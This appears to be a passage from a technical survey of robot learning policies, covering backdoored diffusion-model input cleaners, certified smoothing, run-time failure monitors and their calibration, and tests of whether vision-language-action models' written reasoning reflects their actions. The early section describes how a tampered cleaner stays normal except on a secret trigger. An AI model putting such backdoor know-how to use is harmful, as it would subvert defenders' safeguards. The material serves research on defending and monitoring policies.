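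*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After cleaning, accuracy was 89.2% on ordinary images and 86.3% on attacked ones. Accuracy stayed near 90% as the permitted pixel change grew from 4 to 20 brightness levels. This suggests that the attack did not account for the cleaner, since an attacker who knew about it should do more damage when allowed larger changes. The Freeway results are a stricter test for policies because SHIFT's attacker knew about the cleaners.

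Tae and Lee tried a much simpler way to clean the input images, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Moderate compression cut the share of successes lost to their patch to 2%. That share was 28.7% when they designed the patch to account for the compression, so the defence still helped, but less than the first result suggested. Success without an attack ranged from 71% to 100% across the compression levels they tested.

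A diffusion model used to clean inputs can itself be attacked. *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes an attacker who tampers with the model before the defender downloads it, or corrupts data that the defender uses to fine-tune it. The model then works normally except on images that contain a secret trigger.

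In the 2024 experiments, a classifier with a tampered cleaner was 89.0% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 84.5% accurate on attacked ones, so a buyer running the usual checks would find little wrong. With the trigger present, the classifier was wrong 81.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the cleaner was untampered. The experiments used image classifiers, but a robot's cleaner could come from the same public model collections, so the cleaner's source and fine-tuning data need the same scrutiny as the policy's.

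### Certified bounds

An attack can never prove that no better attack exists, but a certificate can, within stated limits. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer, and p_B that of the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

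can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, apart from a small statistical uncertainty because p_A and p_B are estimates.

The length in this formula is the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of less than 0.2% of the brightness range in each pixel value if the change is spread evenly. A 32 × 32 sticker that changes each of its values by 0.5 has a length of about 28, which is far outside the guarantee.

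Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which would be impractical for a robot that has to act several times a second. With an untampered diffusion model as the denoiser, they certified correct answers for 61.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.3% at 1.0. Tampering with the denoiser cut the certified share of triggered images at a radius of 0.5 from 59.8% to 8.7%.

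Patil and colleagues tested smoothing on robot policies by measuring success under attack, without computing a certificate. The table shows success on Lift and scores on Push-T.

| Policy and task | Ordinary → smoothed, no attack | Ordinary → smoothed, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Policy, Lift | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.98 |
| VQ-BET, Lift | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.08 → 0.66 |
| Regression, Lift | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.52 |
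| IBC, Lift | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.21 → 0.50 |
| Diffusion Policy, Push-T | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| VQ-BET, Push-T | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.10 |

The 98% on Lift is less reassuring than it looks because it was measured against the attack that recomputes its pattern for each image, which had already proved weaker than a fixed pattern on this task. It is also unclear whether the attack was designed to account for the smoothing.

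Smoothing may fail on Push-T because the attack shifts the actions for most of the noisy copies in the same direction, which makes their average wrong as well. This is more likely than Patil and colleagues' suggestion that smoothing fails because averaging mixes different valid actions. Such mixing should also have ruined the smoothed policy when nobody was attacking it, but its score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. Pan and colleagues also averaged 64 sampled actions on Push-T and lost only two percentage points.

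Even a valid bound on each action would not guarantee that a robot finishes its task, because small errors within that bound can accumulate over a rollout. A guarantee of success also has to account for how the robot and its surroundings respond to those errors.

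## Detecting and correcting failures during operation

No test or defence rules out every failure, so a robot needs a way to detect when a rollout is going wrong. A run-time monitor computes a score at each decision from the policy's inputs, outputs or activations, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unless noted otherwise, the policies in this section learned by imitation.

### Four warning signs

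A policy that predicts 16 actions and carries out 8 will predict the remaining 8 again at its next decision. If the two predictions disagree, the policy may be behaving erratically. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel based on this idea. To compute its score, STAC, Sentinel samples many action sequences at each decision, measures the distance between the old and new distributions over the overlapping actions, and adds up these distances over the rollout. Comparing single samples would be misleading, because a policy that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right at both decisions gives conflicting samples half the time, even though the distance between the two distributions is zero.

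The spread among samples at a single decision is another sign. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), measures this spread by entropy because variance can be high even when the policy is choosing between clear options. If half the sampled steering actions are −1 and half are +1, the variance is 1. If the samples are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the policy has no clear plan, yet the variance is only 0.33. With the actions sorted into eight bins, the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3 bits in the second, so the even spread correctly scores as more uncertain.

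Unfamiliar observations can also warn of failure. FIPER trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a frozen, random network on observations from successful rollouts. The trained network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which compares several scores of this kind. The most consistent score, logpZO, fits a flow-matching model to data from successful rollouts and runs it backwards to turn each new observation into a noise vector. An unusually long vector indicates an unfamiliar observation.

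A policy can also be consistent but wrong, for example when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough to notice a stalled robot.

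### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors use conformal calibration, which needs only successful rollouts. Suppose a developer records 19 of them, notes the highest score in each and sorts these maxima. The three largest are 4.1, 4.6 and 5.3. For n rollouts and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the maximum with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest maximum, 4.6.

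If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With only 19 rollouts, the threshold has about an 8% chance of being so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%. A stricter 5% target requires at least 19 rollouts, but Agia and colleagues had only ten for their real robot. With ten, even a threshold at the highest recorded score guarantees only that the average false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

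The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that output random numbers would satisfy it and detect about 10% of failures. The guarantee also doesn't cover changed conditions. If new lighting raises the score of every successful rollout above 4.6, every success will cause a false alarm.

FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes over time because normal scores vary with the phase of a task. It averages the scores from successful rollouts at each moment, then uses calibration to set a margin above that average so that the target false-alarm rate still applies to the whole rollout.

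If a robot has two failure monitors and stops only when both raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate cannot exceed either monitor's own rate. If it stops when either raises an alarm, the rates can add up, so two monitors with 5% targets may give a combined rate of 10%.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies. In a simulated task that required two mobile robots to close a box, the policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The table covers both conditions.

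| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 77% | 9% |
| Sentinel (either of the two) | 100% | 13% |
| Unfamiliar images (CLIP features) | 100% | 32% |

The image-based monitor raised an alarm in every rollout with unfamiliar boxes, including the successful ones. An unfamiliar observation is therefore weak evidence of failure if the policy can generalise. Sentinel raised alarms after an average of 5.5 seconds with familiar boxes and 14 seconds with unfamiliar ones.

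STAC did much worse when the policy failed in a consistent way, detecting 44% of such failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% and the false-alarm rate as high as 40%.

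FAIL-Detect is designed to avoid the time that sampling takes. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per decision for STAC with 256 samples, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. They tested diffusion and flow-matching policies on four simulated tasks, sometimes raising the camera by 10 centimetres during the rollout, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures use FAIL-Detect's best-performing score in each case, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

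The real-robot trials also show that the conformal guarantee can fail when the scene changes. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on familiar scenes and then crumpled the towel or changed its colour, some monitors flagged nearly every rollout. Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new scene helped, but the robot must first succeed there several times.

FIPER raises an alarm only when, over a short window of recent decisions, the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions have high entropy. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting, stacking and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope and pushing a chair). The table shows averages over the five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the time limit.

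| Rule for an alarm | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signs, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signs, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either sign, conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |

Römer and colleagues emphasise the rule in the second row, which has a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. However, its threshold lacks the conformal guarantee, and it raised an alarm in more than a third of successful rollouts. The rule in the third row gives very early warnings mainly because it flags almost every rollout.

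### Rollout length as a confound

A failed rollout usually continues until the time limit, while a successful one ends early, so a monitor can look accurate by measuring little more than elapsed time. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows this on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where successful rollouts took a median of 13 decisions and failed ones took 28. The number of decisions alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When compared on only the first five decisions of each rollout, four detectors ranked a failure above a success 44% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

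On the T-shaped block task, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC, while Römer and colleagues measured 71% on data from the same study. The results may differ because the original score is a running total, which keeps growing in long rollouts, whereas the later comparison scored recent decisions. Römer and colleagues also found that running totals raise accuracy but delay the alarm, and that they work best when failures last much longer than successes.

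A fair test of early warning compares rollouts up to the same time. For later warnings, the comparison can include only rollouts still running at a given step. The ones that go on to succeed are unusually slow successes, but they are also the ones the monitor has to evaluate at that step.

### Monitors for vision-language-action models

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's last-layer activations, using both successful and failed rollouts. In simulation with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a version that adds up its predictions over time ranked a failed rollout above a successful one 78% of the time on tasks missing from its training data, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per decision, but training it requires collecting failed rollouts. The real-robot study used 30 for each of 13 tasks.

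The activations may reveal a failure only after it has begun. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares alarm times with when GPT-5.2 judged each failure to have started. SAFE's alarms came late in three of four settings, and the longest average delay was 27% of the rollout, with OpenVLA on unseen tasks. The paper's own monitor raised its alarms slightly before the start in all four settings, though a language model's judgement is an imperfect reference.

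*OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a VLA attends to the objects its task requires. Across four VLAs, it detected 87% to 100% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% to 5% of successes. The median alarm came after 5 to 12 seconds and saved 39% to 72% of the failed rollout's time. In most of the failures it missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it, so monitoring attention is better for detecting misunderstood instructions than failed grasps.

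### Keeping a monitor accurate

Developers can prepare a monitor for changed conditions by training and calibrating it on altered rollouts. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAFE with added objects and reworded instructions. The monitor then separated failures from successes better in all four settings, two simulated and two real. For π0 on a real robot, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. This was still below the 0.73 that raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored, because failures were common.

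A monitor can also keep learning while the robot works. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, refit only the last linear layer of their monitor after each rollout, using the rollout's outcome as the label. They also adjust the threshold after every success:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (A − 0.1),

where A is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate must be within about two percentage points of 10%, even if conditions have changed. It could still be much higher for a while after a change, and the rule gives no guarantee about detection.

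Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on real robot arms, switching the task and the fine-tuned policy without signaling the change to the monitor. After the switch, a fixed monitor correctly rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful run of the same task in 54% of comparisons, while an updated monitor did so in 66%.

### What to do after an alarm

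Suppose 5% of rollouts fail, and a monitor detects 90% of the failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms interrupt a robot that would have succeeded. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how the system responds to an alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate when stopping and starting again saves time. Suppose 10% of attempts fail after 60 seconds, successful attempts take 20 seconds, and a reset takes 120 seconds. Without a monitor, completing the task takes 40 seconds on average, including resets and repeated attempts. A false alarm 10 seconds into a good attempt costs the 120-second reset plus a fresh 40-second average, and saves the 10 seconds that remained, a net loss of 150 seconds. The highest false-alarm rate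 at which the monitor still pays for itself is

(failure rate × time saved per failure) / (success rate × time lost per false alarm).

For a detector that recognises every failure at once, the limit on the false-alarm rate is (0.1 × 60) / (0.9 × 150), or 4.4%. For one that detects 80% of failures after 40 seconds, the limit falls to 1.2%. Calibrating the second detector to a 10% false-alarm rate would waste more time than it saved.

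In simulations of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that caught every failure would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but none of 15 comparisons established that acting on their alarms was better than never intervening. These results account for time and resets. If a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment, a much higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable.

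**Stopping** suits a slow arm that can hold its position safely, but it is a poor choice for a robot that must keep moving to stay balanced. It also leaves the task unfinished.

Asking a person to check alarms avoids many unnecessary resets, since the person can dismiss false ones. The person's corrections also show the policy how to recover, as in DAgger. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) diagnoses failures afterward by tracing them to the demonstrations that most influenced them.

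Resampling can help if the policy happened to sample a poor action but could also produce better ones. It has no effect on a regression policy and little effect on a generative policy with only one mode.

A simpler controller can back the arm away before the policy tries again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved simulated rollouts at every chunk boundary and restarted them repeatedly from each point, using one of two responses. In the first, the policy continued with slight random disturbances to the arm. In the second, a script froze the arm, lowered and released any held object, and retracted the arm before the policy resumed.

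Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, 14 had at least one saved point from which continuing was likely to succeed half the time or more. That number rose to 34 when switching to a scripted fallback was also an option. In the other 32, neither response met this standard at any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have rescued the attempt. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely. Developers should therefore test the fallback and the monitor together. If a blocked camera could trigger the alarm, the fallback also needs different inputs from those the policy uses.

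### Choosing among samples before acting

A system can also try to prevent a bad action by sampling several chunks and carrying out the one that a critic rates highest. Suppose 60% of samples at a critical moment are good. With four independent samples, at least one is good 97% of the time, so a perfect critic would raise success at that moment from 60% to 97%. Now suppose the critic approves 90% of good samples and 30% of bad ones, and the system picks an approved sample at random. The chosen sample is good with probability

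0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%.

Drawing more samples would not raise this figure, because the critic would keep approving the same proportion of bad ones.

The delay from generating extra samples depends on the policy. *SAFE* reports that generating ten samples instead of one took 1.52 times as long for π0 and 2.21 times as long for π0-FAST on a desktop graphics card. Scoring the samples adds further delay.

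Critic-based guidance avoids the need for many samples by changing the action as the policy generates it. For a flow policy, a simple version adds a push towards a higher score at each step:

x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · [v + λ · ∇Q],

where v is the usual velocity, ∇Q is the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest and λ sets the strength. The policy's weights stay fixed, as they do when developers steer its activations or learn its input noise.

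Attarian and colleagues found that the critic's training data mattered more than how they trained it. Learning from failures gave the critic an advantage over imitation, which remained even with only 500 rollouts per task in total. Rollouts from a different policy also helped, though slightly less. On four tasks with a real robot arm, a critic trained on both successes and failures raised the success rate, but one trained only on successes gave no benefit. In simulation, continuing to train the critic on new attempts raised the success rate faster than PPO fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning eventually reached a higher rate.

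A world model can replace the critic by predicting the outcome of each sampled chunk. Selection then favours chunks whose outcomes the model overestimates. In the earlier example of two routes to a cup, the robot would always take the shortcut, which usually fails in reality.

### Constraints and infeasible plans

Some requirements, such as keeping clear of a known obstacle, can be enforced without a learned critic. The simplest method is to move the finished action to the nearest permitted value, but the result may be unlike anything in the demonstrations. Applying the constraint during sampling lets the remaining sampling steps make the action more like those in the demonstrations.

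In the steering example from the first section, suppose the obstacle covers −0.5 to 0.5 and the starting noise is 0.2. Two sampling steps give 0.10 and then a final action of 0.20, which hits the obstacle. Correcting only the final action gives 0.50, at the obstacle's edge. If the system instead moves the first result from 0.10 to 0.50, the second step takes it to 0.76, which is clear of the obstacle and closer to the demonstrated action of 1.

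SafeDiffuser, a 2023 method by Xiao and colleagues, corrects diffusion plans by solving a small optimisation problem at each denoising step. These corrections add up, so one that takes 5 milliseconds delays the plan by 50 milliseconds over ten steps. Points in the plan can also get stuck at the edge of an obstacle. Any safety guarantee depends on knowing where the obstacle is and on the robot following the plan closely.

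Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) developed a way to find infeasible plans without a list of constraints. It works with diffusion planners such as Diffuser. One adds some noise to a finished plan, lets the planner denoise it and measures how far the result has moved:

restoration gap = average of ‖plan − restored plan‖.

Suppose good plans pass an obstacle at −1 or +1, and the denoiser returns each noisy plan to the nearer of these. A plan that runs into the obstacle at 0 moves by 1, while a plan at +1 with a little noise added returns almost exactly to where it began. Too much noise makes good plans look suspect as well. If signal and noise have equal variance, 16% of the noisy copies of the plan at +1 end up at −1, so the plan moves by 0.32 on average.

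Repeating this process for every plan is slow, so Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict the gap and used its gradient to guide the planner towards plans with smaller gaps. They report better planning on three offline benchmarks. A large gap means that a plan is unlike the training data, so the gap would not reveal a newly built wall across a familiar route.

Lee and colleagues also use the gap predictor to highlight transitions that are likely to fail, with an attribution map that shows how much each part of the plan contributed to the predicted gap. In a maze, for example, the map might mark a step that passes through a wall. It explains the predictor's score, which may be wrong, but not why the planner generated that step. One could test the map by replacing the marked steps with their restored versions. If the map has identified the source of the problem, this should reduce the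 gap and the failure rate more than replacing the same number of unmarked steps.

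## Explaining a policy's decisions to people

What people need from an explanation depends on their job. Someone working beside a robot needs to predict its next move, a tester needs to spot a flawed policy before anyone deploys it, and an accident investigator needs to know what made the robot act as it did. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a plausible one fits what people saw but may be wrong about the cause.

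### The warning from saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, often found by blurring or masking one small region at a time. Researchers have used such maps to explain the behavior of game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behavior based on saliency maps from 11 papers and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

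A famous claim concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When a tunnel opens in the wall, the map lights up around it, so observers conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it. Atrey and colleagues made this change in the game itself, so the agent still saw a valid game image. The bright area became fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The map therefore depended heavily on location. (They measured the map and not where the paddle sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels.)

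In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed, reset, randomised or counted down the score. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, yet the map hardly changed. The agent evidently relied on the score, but the map didn't show how. Enemies also seemed brighter when they were close to the player, but moving them nearer or farther away had no detectable effect on their brightness.

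Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need testing. They recommend stating which concept the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. This practice also suits other kinds of explanation.

### Generating a counterfactual observation

A counterfactual observation shows what would have had to be different for the policy to act differently. Given an observation o and an alternative action a′, one looks for the observation o′ that

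minimises ‖o′ − o‖, subject to π(o′) = a′.

For example, a Pac-Man agent might take a detour to reach a pill. If it takes the direct path when a ghost is missing from the image, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

Searching over all possible pixel changes would usually produce faint noise that tells a person nothing, like the adversarial inputs described earlier. Researchers therefore use a generative model to keep the altered image realistic. The policy does not have to be generative, and in the two studies below it was an ordinary game-playing network trained by reinforcement learning.

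In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to compress a game frame while discarding whatever reveals the agent's action. They trained a generator to rebuild the frame from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. The generator therefore has to get information about the action from the probabilities, so giving it probabilities that favour another action produces the counterfactual frame.

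Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the problem as image translation. Frames in which the agent goes left form one collection and frames in which it goes right form another, and a network G learns to convert between them, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. Training rewards realistic frames that match the target action, and penalises

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖,

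where s is the original frame and a the original action. This term converts the frame to the new action and back again, which discourages the network from changing anything irrelevant.

When Huber and colleagues fed the generated frames back to the agents, 46% to 70% produced the intended action, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. A tester should therefore run the policy on every generated image and discard those that don't produce the intended action. The agents normally see four successive frames, which show movement, but Huber and colleagues repeated one generated frame four times, so the agents saw no movement.

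*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain decisions through counterfactual states. Three of them use generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to recognise its output. Diffusion models could also generate these states. The SHIFT attack already uses one to do so, but an explainer would look for the smallest change that alters the action instead of the most harmful change.

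If the policy samples its actions, the starting noise alone can change the action, as in the steering example. The tester should therefore use the same starting noise for both observations, or compare many samples from each.

### Do counterfactuals help people?

Olson and colleagues tested whether people without machine-learning expertise could spot a flawed agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents that earned similar scores, but one could not see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which was flawed. They then studied 20 pairs of original and altered frames with the differences highlighted, and noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to. Finally, they saw a chart of their answers and guessed again.

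Half of the 60 participants saw generated frames. The other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million stored frames.

| Altered frame | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Nearest real frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

The generated frames helped because they never moved the flawed agent's ship. The real frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and some participants found them confusing. The fall from 19 to 14 could be due to chance, but generated frames clearly worked better. Olson and colleagues chose a training setting specifically for the flawed agent so that the changes in its frames would be easy to see, but a real tester would not know which agent needed this treatment.

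Understanding an agent's strategy is harder than noticing that it ignores an object. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so one focused on edible blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on avoiding ghosts. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. They scored 0.80 out of 3 on average without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with the new one.

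The last figure may be too favorable because Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who received counterfactuals but never looked at them. This rule could only remove people from the groups that received counterfactuals. Each group began with 30 people, and the final groups had 30, 28 and 23.

Better understanding also did not help participants choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. That choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an agent that takes risks can score more than one that survives longer. Participants who saw the new counterfactuals scored about twice as well as those who saw none, but they were no more satisfied. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people can do.

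### Imagined futures

A system with a world model can show people a picture or video of what it predicts. This explains the system's action only if the prediction helped produce that action.

A planner that compares predicted outcomes chooses its actions based on those predictions, so showing people a prediction can faithfully explain a choice even when the prediction is wrong. In the earlier example of two routes to a cup, the planner's video would show the arm passing through a box. An investigator would want to see this error because it is why the planner chose the shortcut.

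A policy can also generate a future image and then use it as an input when producing the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes CoT-VLA as working this way. The image can influence the action, but the policy may still rely mostly on the current camera view.

If a developer runs a separate world model on an action the policy has already chosen, the resulting video shows only what that model predicts will happen. It could show a careful grasp even though the policy merely replayed a memorised movement, so an accurate prediction would not make the video a faithful explanation of how the policy chose the action.

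Images of a planner's predictions can also mislead people. Many world models predict a compressed list of numbers, which a decoder turns into an image for people to look at. If the numbers don't encode whether a cup is full, the decoder may still draw coffee in it, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the planner accounted for the risk of a spill.

To test whether an imagined future influences a robot arm's actions, one can replace that future while keeping the camera images, instruction and sampling noise the same. If the new future shows the hand reaching left, the arm should tend to go left. A scrambled future serves as a control, since any unfamiliar input might disturb the arm. For a planner, one can lower the predicted success of the chosen route and see whether the planner switches to another.

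### Reasoning written before acting

In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a vision-language-action model to write out its reasoning step by step before producing an action. The model uses this text as input when choosing the action, so a person can read and correct the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues report that human corrections raised the policy's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This shows that the text can influence the action, but not that the policy's own text gives its real reasons.

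Trinh and colleagues tested how reasoning influences DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each chunk of ten actions. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. The ten tasks came from LIBERO's Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Each row of the table covers 600 simulated rollouts.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
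| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 48 points, and all ten tasks improved. The policy was therefore using the object names in its reasoning. It also depended on the instruction, since success remained 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points before running this condition. In the other suites, corrupting the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

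In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about a version of DeepThinkVLA trained further with reinforcement learning. In 100 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing its claims about what to do next, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these rates differed from 86% by a statistically significant amount.

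The edits changed the robot's movements. Gibberish changed 22% of the gripper commands in the edited chunks, while reversing the intended action changed 19%. Because gibberish had a similar effect, the 19% does not show that the gripper was following the text.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the policy wrote with what the gripper did. After the policy stated an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved the right way 9% of the time and the wrong way 15% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, they moved by no more than 2 millimetres. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the policy can mention a grasp several chunks before the hand reaches the object. The wrong movements are harder to explain this way, and a person should not rely on the word "release" to predict that the gripper will open.

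Two differences in design help reconcile the studies. Karnik and colleagues always gave the policy a correct instruction, which could make up for bad reasoning, and they included suites where the scene identifies the task. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, swapping object names led to an average loss of about 8 points across the four suites, compared with 19 on Goal alone. But Karnik and colleagues' interval for wrong object names runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, which excludes even an 8-point loss, so differences between the edits or the versions of the policy probably matter too. An operator of DeepThinkVLA should take a wrong object name in its reasoning seriously but should not expect the text to predict the details of the movement.

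Other policies may behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave GraspVLA reasoning from one task and an instruction from another. GraspVLA did the task described in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never did the instructed task.

### Reasoning in driving models

The driving model Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, writes a short reason before it generates a trajectory. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's written reason cited the green light for traffic going straight. When Karnik and colleagues replaced that reason with text about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed towards the stop line. The lowest average error among six sampled trajectories fell from 8.8 metres to 2.0.

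A separate model was trained to detect when the driving model's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better words, leaving the driving model unchanged. An AI judge rated 90% of the steered reasoning correct, up from 76%. On 300 difficult simulated clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32.

This gain may come partly from how they chose the clips. They picked clips where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path, and a second attempt at these might go better even without steering. On the other 588 clips, collisions rose from 98 to 104. However, choosing the best of four unsteered reasons left collisions on the difficult clips at 46, so a second attempt alone does not readily explain the improvement.

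The number of statements about braking also more than doubled, and the total slowing measured after them nearly tripled. This is weaker evidence of influence, because the total would grow with the number of statements even if the car slowed for other reasons.

Accurate reasoning does not guarantee good driving. Chembu (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no statistical correlation between how accurately driving VLAs answer questions about causes and how accurately they predict trajectories. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy decided. In its human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with better trajectories. Training for faithfulness made a policy 1.6 times as responsive to rare scenarios in a synthetic test,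 which suggests that faithfulness can improve robustness as well as explanation.

Editing the text shows whether the reasoning affects the action, but the text may still misidentify what the policy responded to in the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a second intervention, removing the object named in the reasoning from the scene and having the model regenerate both text and trajectory. If a car supposedly slowed for a cyclist, it should slow less when the cyclist is gone. If only the text changes, the cyclist probably was not the reason the car slowed.

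### Tracing a decision to demonstrations

An investigator may also want to know which training data led to a decision. Retraining the policy once without each demonstration would answer this, but at enormous cost. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained policy:

change after removing demonstration i ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, f is the quantity of interest, ℓᵢ is the training loss on demonstration i, and H is the curvature of the average loss. The gradients ∇ measure how f and ℓᵢ respond to small changes in the policy's parameters.

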